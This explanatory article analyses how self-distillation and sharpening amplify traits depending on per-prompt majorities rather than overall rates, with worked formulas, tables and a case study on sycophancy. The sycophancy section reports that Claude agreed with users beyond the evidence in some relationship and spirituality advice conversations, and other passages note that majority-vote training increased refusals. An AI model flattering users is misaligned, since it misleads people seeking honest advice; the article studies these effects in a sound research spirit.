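# Which habits self-distillation amplifies: majorities on each prompt versus majorities overall

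## Self-distillation, sharpening and two ways to count a trait

Self-distillation means training a language model on outputs or probabilities that the model or an earlier copy of it produced. Developers use it because human-written answers are expensive and because it often makes a model better at mathematics or programming. It also strengthens some of the model's habits and erases others.

Suppose developers try a model on 100 prompts. Five ask for a comparison of several products, and 70 per cent of the model's replies to those contain a table. It almost never uses a table on the other 95, so tables appear in about 3.5 per cent of all replies. The claim to be tested is that self-distillation favours the outputs the model already prefers on each prompt. If so, tables should become close to certain on the five comparison prompts, even though their low overall rate might suggest that further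 training on typical outputs would remove them. The other 95 prompts should make little difference. By the same reasoning, a habit that is common overall should disappear from the prompts where it has only a minority of the probability.

### One distribution for each prompt

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y, written π(y | x). Given a different prompt, it assigns a different set of probabilities. A trait is any recognisable property of responses, such as agreeing with the user or solving a problem by writing code. Its per-prompt rate is the total probability, on one particular prompt, of all the responses that show it:

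r(x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over the responses y that show the trait.

The overall rate is the average of r(x) over a stated set of prompts, so it depends on which prompts are in the set. With more shopping questions in the set, the same model would have had a higher overall rate for tables. The average also does not show how the trait is spread across prompts. An overall rate of 30 per cent may mean a rate of 30 per cent on every prompt, or a rate close to 100 per cent on three prompts in ten and zero on the rest.

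The local majority is the behaviour or answer with the most probability on one particular prompt, even if that probability is below half. If a maths problem draws three answers with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the first is the local majority. What counts as "the same answer" is partly a choice, since ten differently worded solutions that all end in 42 can be counted as ten responses or as one answer.

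### Four ways for a model to learn from itself

The simplest form of self-distillation is plain copying. The model generates responses, and developers fine-tune it (train it further) to make those responses more likely, without anyone checking or sorting them first.

A second form adds selection. The model writes several candidates for each prompt, and only some become training data. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as generate-then-filter and lists the usual filters: whether the final answer is correct, whether it matches the majority of the samples, or whether the model, acting as judge, approves it. The correctness filter uses information from outside the model, while the other two rely only on the model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score, and its counterpart to the correctness filter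 is a correctness reward, which the model receives when its answer matches a known or checkable solution.

Majority-vote training turns that opinion into a score. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, set out the standard procedure. The model samples a batch of answers to one problem, the most frequent answer becomes the provisional label, and every response that ends in it earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. A penalty of strength β discourages large departures from the current probabilities. If one kept the reward fixed and trained all the way to the optimum, a majority answer with probability p would move to

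p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The odds in favour of the leading answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β), though real training goes only part of the way before the next vote. He et al. place the vote within a larger family of self-rewards, which are computed from the model's own outputs or confidence without outside labels. Other self-rewards score a response by its probability or by the model's confidence in each successive word.

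When the top answers to a prompt are almost equally common, a less common one can come out ahead in a small sample, but this rarely happens when one answer has a clear lead. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, calculates that with 32 samples per round, an answer that starts at 75 per cent or more has at least a 98 per cent probability of keeping its lead through ten rounds, whether or not it is right. That calculation treats one prompt in isolation. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) disputes the whole prompt-level account for ordinary training, arguing that updates carry over from one problem to another.

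The fourth form has the model imitate a copy of itself that is given extra information, which may be a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt or an instruction to be concise. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) connects the idea to context distillation, in which a model learns to behave without an instruction as it would have behaved with it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) analyses a version in which the student makes several attempts at a question and a checker marks the correct ones. A slowly updated copy of the student then reads one correct attempt and supplies the probabilities that the student should match. This method discards no attempts, but the teacher gives higher probabilities to responses that resemble the demonstration, and demonstrations come most often from the kind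 of solution the model already tends to produce.

### Why plain copying does not amplify

Suppose the model from the opening example writes 1,000 replies to a product comparison. About 700 contain a table, and a model fitted to those replies learns to produce tables about 70 per cent of the time, as before. The general argument takes one line. Training on a response moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the logarithm of its probability. Averaged over the model's own samples, that direction is

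Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. A rare response pushes harder when it appears, and appears less often, and the two effects cancel exactly. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, therefore describe naive self-training as a fixed point.

This holds on average, but a single run can still deviate. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) studies an idealised chain in which each generation learns from a finite sample of the one before. The expected frequency of every outcome stays constant from step to step, yet each chain ends up, with probability one, producing a single outcome for ever. Chance decides which outcome that is, with odds set by the starting frequencies, so a trait that begins at 30 per cent takes over in about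 30 per cent of the chains and dies out in the rest. Mixing in even a little fresh outside data at every step prevents the collapse.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, find much the same in the parameters of a language model. Expected probabilities stay the same, apart from small corrections that depend on the step size, while accumulated sampling noise lowers the expected entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The proof requires a condition on the shape of the entropy along each update. Their theory predicts the same fall when training makes every sampled response less likely instead of more likely, and an experiment with the sign reversed showed the rare but pronounced drops in entropy that they predicted. Sampling noise explains this result, but a simple preference for popular responses would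 not.

*SPECTRUM* (2026) shows that the cancellation also requires samples from the model's exact distribution and a loss that uses the full log-probability of each response. Real training seldom meets these conditions. Many training programs divide the loss by the length of the response, which turns the sum above into the gradient of the average of 1/length. This gradient is not zero, so the first update nudges the model towards shorter answers. Finite datasets and altered sampling settings add further distortions.

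So training a model on its own unselected samples can change it, but does not systematically favour the most common response to each prompt. To amplify a trait consistently across runs, something has to select or skew the samples. This fits the results in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), where traits mostly held steady or faded when the samples were unselected, and grew reliably only under continued training that favoured the model's own recent outputs.

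The tilt can be very modest. Zhang and colleagues did not filter samples for correctness and changed only the temperature and truncation used in sampling. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so values below 1 exaggerate the differences between options and values above 1 flatten them. Truncation discards the least likely options. After fine-tuning on one sample per problem, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3 per cent of the problems in a programming benchmark on a single attempt, up from 42.4 per cent. In a stress test at a temperature of 2 without truncation, the score still reached 48.1 per cent, although about 62 per cent of the training samples contained no usable code. Good programs in the training data can hardly account for that gain, so most of it must have come from the altered probabilities.

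### The sharpening account

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) provides the general theory behind the claim. It explains how a model can improve by training on its own outputs, which give it no new information, by proposing that the model already has the information but can't easily reach it. Finding the most probable complete response to a prompt can be computationally intractable, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. The model can therefore serve as its own verifier, and training on the results of a compute-heavy search can teach it to produce them directly.

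The verifier's score is the self-reward. It could be a confidence measure or the verdict of the model acting as a judge, but for the theory Huang and colleagues use the simplest option, the log-probability that the original model gives to the whole response:

r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x).

Sharpening, in their sense, is any process that tilts the model towards responses with a higher self-reward. With this self-reward, sharpening moves probability towards the responses the model was already most likely to give to each prompt. The target for a prompt x is y*(x), the base model's most likely response. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on y*(x) for all but a fraction ε of prompts.

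In that definition, the target y*(x) depends only on the prompt x. The mix of prompts comes in only afterwards, when one counts how many of them meet the standard. The objective does not include how often a trait occurs across the whole set of prompts, so a trait with an overall rate of 3.5 per cent gets no penalty for being rare.

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of reaching the target. In the first, the model samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward (best-of-N selection), and is then trained on the kept responses by ordinary fine-tuning. With enough prompts and samples, the result converges on a sharpened model. The number of samples needed depends on coverage, which is roughly how much probability the base model already gives to y*(x). If the most likely response has a probability of one in a thousand, best-of-50 selection will usually miss it,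 and the model will be trained on a less likely response instead.

The second is a regularised version. It maximises the expected self-reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The exact solution has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)·exp(r_self(y | x)/β) = π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

Each prompt's distribution is thus raised to a power and rescaled to add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that a model can also learn this power distribution by fine-tuning on samples from it. With β = 1/2 the power is 3, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes eight times as likely. The comparison is always between responses to the same prompt.

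The two methods differ when two responses are almost equally likely. Best-of-N selection picks the likelier one, however small the difference, provided both appear in the sample. The regularised version widens a small gap only slowly, and the guarantee Huang and colleagues prove for it assumes a minimum margin between the top response and the rest.

Sharpening helps only if a model's likely responses are good ones. In the paper's tests on seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next word at each step. On a set of competition maths problems, correct solutions from the model Phi3.5-Mini had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. But the objective doesn't test for correctness, so it would reinforce a wrong answer or a tiresome mannerism just as readily if the most likely response to a prompt contained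 one.

This theory does not apply directly to traits, because it ranks complete responses, word for word, and a trait can appear in many different responses. A trait may have most of the probability on a prompt but be spread over thousands of wordings, while a rival trait's probability is concentrated in one stock sentence. Raising each response's probability to a power can then favour the stock sentence. Majority-vote training avoids this problem because it adds up the votes for each answer before assigning rewards.

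### The context includes the text so far

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Zhang and colleagues call this combination a context. Each context has its own local majority, so the majority can change in the middle of a response. For example, few answers to a geometry problem may begin by importing a Python library, but an answer that does will almost certainly continue with more code.

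Zhang and colleagues distinguish "locks", where one token is clearly right and many wrong tokens share the remaining probability, from "forks", where several continuations are plausible and lead to different solutions. Truncation at a lock removes nearly everything except the most likely token. At a fork, several options survive, and a temperature above 1 then makes their probabilities more even. The same settings therefore sharpen the distribution at locks and flatten it at forks. The effect shows up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. On the hardest problems for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, pass@5 rose from 31.1 to 54.1 per cent. This was a larger gain than the model made on single attempts, which would be unlikely if it had collapsed onto one solution per prompt.

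Sharpening each token also differs from sharpening whole responses, and Tomihari and Sato work out the difference. If two next tokens are equally likely, they stay equally likely at a low temperature, but the power distribution favors the one whose continuations are more predictable, since its probability is concentrated in fewer complete responses. Huang and colleagues show that the difference stops mattering for the top response once a single complete response holds more than half the probability on a prompt, because taking the most likely token at every step is then guaranteed to produce it.

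## How the same overall rate can lead to opposite outcomes

Suppose two models both show a trait in 40 per cent of their replies overall. The first shows it at a rate of 0.40 on every prompt. The second shows it at a rate of 0.55 on 70 per cent of prompts and 0.05 on the remaining 30 per cent. If sharpening works on each prompt separately, the first model loses the trait altogether, while the second ends up showing it on 70 per cent of prompts, so the overall rate is not enough to predict the outcome.

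### Two update rules on one prompt

For a single prompt, each of the model's possible replies either shows the trait or doesn't. The replies that show it have total probability p, and the rest have total probability 1 − p. For now, we treat each group as a single reply. The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are zero when p is one half, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower.

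Raising both probabilities to a power a and rescaling them gives

p′ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a · log(p/(1 − p)).

Each round therefore multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2, which corresponds to β = 1 in the regularised objective of Huang and colleagues, a rate of 0.60 rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. A rate of 0.40 falls by the same steps, to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying by a number greater than 1 can't change the sign of the log-odds, so the rate never crosses one half, and a rate of exactly one half stays there.

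The idealised majority-vote update of He and colleagues adds a constant to the majority's log-odds instead of multiplying them:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β, if p is above one half.

If p is above one half, the trait's log-odds rise by 1/β, so with β = 1 a rate of 0.60 goes to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. If p is below one half, most responses lack the trait, and its log-odds fall by 1/β.

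| Starting rate | Power update (a = 2), rounds 1 to 3 | Majority vote (β = 1), rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.31, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.20, 0.08, 0.03 |
| 0.51 | 0.52, 0.54, 0.58 | 0.74, 0.88, 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.92, 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.99, then above 0.999 | 0.96, 0.99, 0.99 |

The vote adds the same amount to a trait's log-odds however large its lead, so a trait at 0.51 gains as much as one at 0.90 and passes 0.95 in three rounds. The power update needs seven rounds to take a trait from 0.51 to that level, because it multiplies the log-odds, which are close to zero at the start. Once the lead is large, the power update is faster. Both rules push the trait's rate on each prompt towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

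He and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for the voting case, with a single update after each vote. The theorem assumes that the initial majority answer stays the most common and that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. Under these assumptions, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1, and the total probability of all other answers shrinks geometrically.

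In the theorem, each iteration multiplies the remainder by e^(−1/β), so with β = 1 about 37 per cent of it is left each time. The proof gives this rate only if every update reaches its optimum. If each update covers only a fraction η of the distance, the remainder late in training is multiplied by roughly 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)) per iteration. For η = 0.1 and β = 1 that factor is 0.94, so convergence is much slower, but the limit is the same.

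The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the majority answer never changes. For one isolated prompt with a perfect vote, the assumption holds because each update moves the leading answer further ahead of every rival. It can fail if a small sample picks the wrong leader or if training on other prompts changes the model's answers to this one, although it held in a small check that He and colleagues ran with 1,024 votes per round. If the majority does change, the theorem applies only between one change and the next.

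### From single prompts to the overall rate

Under either rule, a prompt that starts above one half ends at 1 and a prompt that starts below ends at 0. Averaging over the set of prompts gives

final overall rate = share of prompts with r(x) > 1/2.

A prompt's starting rate affects the final overall rate only through whether it is above, below or exactly one half. A prompt at 0.51 counts as much as a prompt at 0.99, and a prompt at exactly one half counts as half a prompt if chance breaks the tie.

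Majority voting over repeated samples of each question leads to the same limit without any training. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that for yes-or-no decisions, as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which a single call is right more than half the time. Replacing "is right" with "shows the trait" gives the formula above.

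A model might have a per-prompt rate of 0.45 on 70 per cent of prompts and 0.90 on the other 30 per cent. Its overall rate is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 58.5 per cent, so most of its replies show the trait. But the trait has a local majority on only 30 per cent of prompts, so the overall rate falls to 30 per cent. In the uneven model from the start of this section, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 40 per cent. Most of its replies lack the trait, but the trait has a local majority on 70 per cent of prompts, so the overall rate rises to 70 per cent.

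| Model and update | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.90, power (a = 2) | 58.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% | 41.7% | 32.7% | 30% |
| 0.45 and 0.90, vote (β = 1) | 58.5% | 45.0% | 36.5% | 32.6% | 31.0% | 30% |
| 0.55 and 0.05, power (a = 2) | 40.0% | 42.0% | 48.3% | 58.3% | 67.3% | 70% |
| 0.55 and 0.05, vote (β = 1) | 40.0% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 67.3% | 69.0% | 70% |

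The overall rate can also rise before it falls. With a milder power of 1.3, the overall rate of the 0.45-and-0.90 model goes up slightly, from 58.5 to 58.8 per cent. The rate on the 0.90 prompts rises quickly because their log-odds are large, while the rate on the 0.45 prompts barely falls because they are so close to even. Developers who measured the trait at this point would conclude that training was strengthening it. With more sharpening, the rate on the 0.45 prompts falls much further, and the overall rate drops by almost half.

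Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) saw this reversal in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, where they asked GPT-3.5 the same multiple-choice questions many times and took the majority answer. On a set of high-school physics questions, accuracy rose and then fell as they added votes. Their explanation uses a model much like the examples here, in which the correct answer has a better than even chance on easy questions and a worse than even chance on hard ones. Adding votes raises accuracy on the easy questions and lowers it on the hard ones, at different speeds. If a single call in the 0.45-and-0.90 model were 58.5 per cent accurate, a vote of three would raise accuracy to 58.9 per cent, a vote of five would lower it to 58.2, and a very large vote would lower it to 30.

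### What a starting average can rule out

The overall rate puts some limits on the outcome. Let m be the starting overall rate and f the share of prompts on which the trait starts above one half. Those prompts alone contribute at least f/2 to m, so f cannot exceed 2m.

The same argument works for the absence of the trait, which has an overall rate of 1 − m. The share of prompts on which the trait starts below one half cannot exceed 2(1 − m). If no prompt is exactly tied, f is everything else, so it is at least 1 − 2(1 − m) = 2m − 1. Since f is also a share, between 0 and 1,

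max(0, 2m − 1) ≤ final overall rate ≤ min(1, 2m).

Both inequalities still hold if ties count as half. No tighter bounds can be derived from m alone. For example, when m = 0.40, a model whose rate is slightly above one half on just under 80 per cent of prompts, and zero on the rest, ends at almost 80 per cent. A model with a rate of 0.40 on every prompt ends at zero.

So sharpening can at most double the overall rate of a trait. In the product-comparison example, tables start at 3.5 per cent overall and can't end above 7 per cent, however the rate is distributed across prompts. They end at 5 per cent, the share of prompts that ask for a comparison. A trait that starts at 90 per cent overall ends at 80 per cent or higher. An overall rate near the middle is useless for predicting the final rate, which at m = 0.50 can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

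Sampling a second reply to each prompt narrows the possible range, sometimes only slightly. Let ν be the share of prompts on which two independent replies both show the trait. Liu derives the best possible bounds on the limit from m and ν together. When ν is greater than m/2, for instance, the upper bound is the smaller of 3m − 2ν and 1. In the tables example, ν is 0.0245, and the range shrinks from 0–7 per cent to 1.4–5.6 per cent. For the uneven model, ν is 0.2125, and the range shrinks only from 0–80 per cent to 2.5–77.5 per cent.

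The outcome depends on how reproducible the replies are. Liu shows that at an overall rate of one half, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two replies to the same prompt. If a model almost always does the same thing when given the same prompt again, the overall rate and a second sample are nearly enough to predict the outcome. If the rate on many prompts is close to one half, developers need far more samples, because telling a rate of 0.55 from one of 0.50 with reasonable confidence takes about 400 replies per prompt.

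### Wordings, answers and behaviours

The derivation so far has treated all replies that show the trait as one response, as a vote on the trait does. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves the equivalent result for answers to problems. With enough samples, majority voting returns the answer with the highest total probability across all the lines of reasoning that lead to it.

A power update on complete responses raises each response's probability to the power a, then adds the results. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a "sum of exponents", in contrast to the "exponent of sums" in low-temperature sampling.

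The order can reverse the outcome. Suppose a trait has a probability of 0.70 on some prompt, spread evenly over ten wordings at 0.07 each, and its rival has 0.30 in a single stock wording. Squaring each wording's probability gives the trait a total of 10 × 0.0049 = 0.049 and the rival 0.09. Rescaling puts the trait at 0.049/0.139, or about 0.35, and a second round lowers it to 0.03. With β = 1, one round of voting on the two behaviours would instead raise the trait from 0.70 to 0.86.

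In general, if the trait has n equally likely wordings and its rival has k,

new log-odds = a · (old log-odds) − (a − 1) · log(n/k).

The last term is a penalty for variety. The trait declines whenever n/k is greater than the old odds, that is, whenever a typical wording of the trait is less likely than a typical wording of the rival. At 0.70 against 0.30 the odds are 2.33, so the trait declines if it has three wordings to the rival's one. With ten wordings to one, it grows only if it starts with more than 91 per cent of the probability.

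Other self-rewards fall between these two cases. He and colleagues work out the optimal update for several of them. With β = 1, their formulas give the following results for the same prompt.

| What the self-reward measures | Trait after one update, from 0.70 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the complete response | 0.35 |
| Probability of the complete response | 0.65 |
| Total probability of the response's group | 0.78 |
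| Membership of the majority group | 0.86 |

The trait shrinks when the reward is based on single responses and grows when it is based on groups. Length also affects the outcome, because a longer reply usually has a lower total log-probability. A reward based on that total therefore works against traits that take many words, such as detailed explanations. Some methods divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which removes most of this disadvantage.

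Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, measured the conflict between likely responses and well-supported answers. They drew eight solutions per problem from each of three models and compared an ordinary vote with one that weighted each solution as a power of 4 would. The weighted vote scored lower in all six mathematics and physics settings. In the worst case, Nemotron-4B's score on olympiad-style maths problems fell from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent, below the 21.5 per cent it scored with a single ordinary sample. On a programming benchmark, the weighting raised two models' scores and lowered the third's.

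In a representative setting, the power weighting raised the average probability of a correct solution from 0.433 to 0.464. But the strongest wrong answer gained more, so the correct answer went from leading it by an average of 0.132 to trailing it by 0.072. As in the ten-wordings example, one very likely route to a wrong answer outweighs several moderately likely routes to the right one. The size of the drop may not carry over to training, because Yang and colleagues trained nothing, and with only eight candidates, such steep weights come close to picking the single most likely solution.

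Voting avoids this problem only if it groups replies in the way that matters. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a table 40 per cent of the time, with bullet points 35 per cent and with plain prose 25 per cent. Tables win a vote among the three formats but lose a vote between "table" and "no table" by 40 to 60. A trait needs more than half the replies to win a yes-or-no vote, but it can win with less when there are more options.

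A majority can also lose if its votes are split among several labels. If 60 per cent of replies show a trait but a program sorts them under twelve labels, each with 5 per cent of all replies, a rival behaviour with 40 per cent under one label wins every vote over a large sample. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that majority-vote training could increase refusals even where most answers had complied. They attribute this to refusals sharing similar wording.

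### The first step and the final state

Wordings are rarely equally likely, so it helps to have a version of the result that works for any distribution. Write R(a) for the trait's total probability after a power update:

R(a) = Σ π(y | x)^a over responses with the trait / Σ π(y | x)^a over all responses.

Differentiating with respect to a and setting a = 1, where nothing has changed yet, gives

R′(1) = Σ π log π over responses with the trait − p · Σ π log π over all responses.

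Let L₁ be the mean log-probability of responses with the trait and L₀ the mean for responses without it. The sum over responses with the trait is pL₁, and the sum over all responses is pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀. Substituting these,

R′(1) = pL₁ − p(pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀) = p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₀).

Tomihari and Sato prove more generally that, for any reward, the rate of change is the covariance between that reward and the log-probability of the response. If the reward is 1 when the response has the trait and 0 when it doesn't, the covariance becomes the expression above.

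The factor p(1 − p) affects only how fast the trait's rate changes. It is largest at one half and close to zero for traits that are nearly absent or nearly universal. The sign of L₁ − L₀ determines the direction. In the ten-wordings example, L₁ is log 0.07 = −2.66 and L₀ is log 0.30 = −1.20, so the initial rate of change is 0.21 × (−1.46), or about −0.31. Raising the power from 1 to 1.1 should therefore lower the trait's rate by three percentage points, and the exact calculation takes it from 0.70 to 0.67.

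The gap equals the trait's log-odds minus the difference in entropy between the two groups of wordings. If both groups are equally varied, the entropies cancel, so the simple rule holds and the trait grows exactly when p is above one half. If the trait comes in more varied forms than its absence, the threshold for growth is higher than one half.

Tomihari and Sato tested the covariance result on competition maths problems by giving the model's solutions artificial rewards, some that rose with log-probability and some that fell. The gain from sampling at a power of 4 grew roughly in line with the covariance, even though 4 is far beyond the first step. In a control with a randomly initialised network, power sampling found more probable responses, but accuracy stayed at zero because probability was unrelated to correctness.

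Prompts with the same rate can change at different speeds. Yang and colleagues show that, for a power a just above 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions is about (a − 1)²/2 times the variance of the log-probability across responses. The same power can therefore barely change the distribution for one prompt and almost collapse it for another. Two prompts that both start with a rate of 0.60 may be far apart after one round, which makes the overall rate during training harder to predict than it appears from the regular sequences in the tables.

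A trait's rate can also move at first in the opposite direction from its eventual change. Suppose a trait has a total probability of 0.70, made up of one wording at 0.20 and fifty at 0.01, while its rival has two wordings at 0.15. The many rare wordings lower L₁, so the trait declines at first, to 0.50 at a power of 2. By then the rare wordings have almost vanished, leaving mainly the response that started at 0.20 and the two that started at 0.15. The trait recovers to 0.61 at a power of 4 and 0.90 at a power of 10, and it tends to 1 as the power grows. When sharpening acts on complete responses, the final overall rate is therefore the share of prompts whose single most likely response shows the trait, whether or not the trait had most of the probability on those prompts.

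## Sycophancy that is rare overall but common in some conversations

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise its users more than the evidence justifies. It is fairly rare in ordinary use but much more common in some kinds of conversation, so its overall rate is a poor predictor of how sharpening would affect it.

### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

The figures from real use come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. Anthropic took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job. These fell into nine domains, including health and wellness (27 per cent), careers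 (26 per cent), relationships (12 per cent) and personal finance (11 per cent).

A second classifier judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. An earlier Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic checked a small subset by hand. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of all guidance conversations, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

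Relationship conversations make up 12 per cent of all conversations and are sycophantic 25 per cent of the time, so they contribute about 3 percentage points of the overall 9 per cent rate. The other eight domains together average just under 7 per cent. Spirituality has the highest rate, but Anthropic aimed its later training at relationships because that domain had the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

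Anthropic also found that users pushed back on what Claude had told them in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. (These two rates imply an overall rate of about 10 per cent, not the reported 9, and the post does not explain the difference.) Anthropic suggests that pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because its training encourages empathy and it has only one side of the story.

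Pushback alone can't explain why sycophancy is more common in relationship conversations, unless it has a much stronger effect there. If pushback added 9 percentage points to the sycophancy rate in every domain, the extra pushback in relationship conversations would raise their rate by only about half a point. The comparison is also observational, and people may push back most in conversations where the model would have been sycophantic anyway.

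### Three readings of a 9 per cent rate

Suppose a developer sharpened a model on conversations like these, treating the conversation before each reply as a separate prompt and classing each reply only as sycophantic or not. Anthropic's actual training used a different kind of reward. The result would depend on how the 9 per cent is spread across prompts. The table applies a power update with a = 2 to three possible distributions.

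| How the 9% is spread | Round 1 | Round 2 | Limit | Chance that a second reply repeats the sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% on every prompt | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 9% |
| 100% on 9% of prompts, 0% elsewhere | 9% | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| 60% on 15% of prompts, 0% elsewhere | 10.4% | 12.5% | 15% | 60% |

Suppose a model is sycophantic in 9 per cent of its replies overall. If that rate is the same on every prompt, most replies to each prompt are frank, and sharpening eliminates sycophancy. If the model is always sycophantic on 9 per cent of prompts and never on the rest, sharpening changes nothing. If it is sycophantic 60 per cent of the time on 15 per cent of prompts and never on the rest, the overall rate rises by two thirds, to 15 per cent. Other distributions could lead to a final rate anywhere between 0 and 18 per cent.

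The 38 per cent rate for spirituality is an average over many different conversations, each of which Anthropic observed only once. Perhaps someone who asks whether a coincidence was a sign nearly always gets a sycophantic reply, and someone who asks how to start meditating never does. Given only the average, sycophancy could be the local majority in anywhere from none to almost 76 per cent of conversations about spirituality. A developer therefore can't conclude, just because the average is below one half, that sharpening would remove the sycophancy there too.

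The classifier also judged whole conversations, while a model learns from individual replies. If conversations contain ten replies each, and every reply has an independent 1 per cent chance of being sycophantic, about 10 per cent of conversations will contain at least one sycophantic reply. A rate of 9 per cent per conversation is therefore compatible with a much lower rate per reply.

Repeated sampling would help separate these cases. A researcher could go back to the point just before a reply in each conversation, generate a second reply, and measure how often the second is sycophantic when the first was. The last column of the table shows that this rate would differ greatly across the three cases.

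Even so, sampling a second reply to each prompt would not be enough to tell whether sharpening would raise or lower sycophancy. Suppose 4.5 per cent of prompts always draw a sycophantic reply and another 22.5 per cent draw one a fifth of the time. The overall rate is again 9 per cent, and the chance that a sycophantic reply is followed by another on the same prompt is again 60 per cent, but sharpening would reduce sycophancy to 4.5 per cent instead of raising it to 15. Researchers would need many replies per prompt, and a classifier accurate enough not to distort the rates.

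### Wording can change the local majority

Experiments that change a question's wording but keep its content come closer to measuring per-prompt rates. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user 93 per cent of the time when the prompt used a casual, friendly framing. On the same items, it agreed 5 per cent of the time under a neutral framing and 2 per cent when the prompt described the model as an expert giving an honest assessment.

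If agreement averages 93 per cent, it must be the local majority on at least 86 per cent of the items. If the three framings were equally common, the overall rate would be 33 per cent, which by itself would allow a final rate anywhere from 0 to 67 per cent. Using the separate rates for each framing narrows the range to between 29 and 38 per cent. Nearly all the remaining sycophancy would be in the casual conversations.

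Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, with 21 ways of presenting a user's opinion. The models used greedy decoding, so a changed answer roughly means that a different answer became the most likely one. When users attributed a wrong answer to both themselves and the model ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"), average accuracy fell from 57 to 28 per cent. Attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Claiming expertise of their own or putting social pressure on the model changed accuracy by no more than 2 points.

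Wording also matters for requests for advice, many of which have no single correct answer. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions and rewrote each as a series of statements with the same content. Three models showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question, but scored 24 percentage points higher when the user asserted something. Scores rose further with the user's stated certainty, and were higher for hobbies and social relationships than for medical or mental health topics. Two of the three models also graded the replies on a 15-point scale, so these averages do not show how often a sycophantic reply would have won a vote. The team collected ten replies per prompt, which could show this.

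### Why the same claim overturns some answers and not others

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the probabilities directly. They used multiple-choice questions and 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. For each question, they read the probability of every option with and without a user's claim that a particular wrong option was right. In log-odds, the correct answer starts with some lead over the wrong one, and the claim removes part of it, which they call the push:

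lead with the claim = lead without the claim − push.

The suggested answer wins only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Within one model, the average push varied by at most a factor of two or three between the least and most certain fifths of its answers, while the lead varied much more. "I think the answer is X" therefore overturned many weakly held answers and few strongly held ones.

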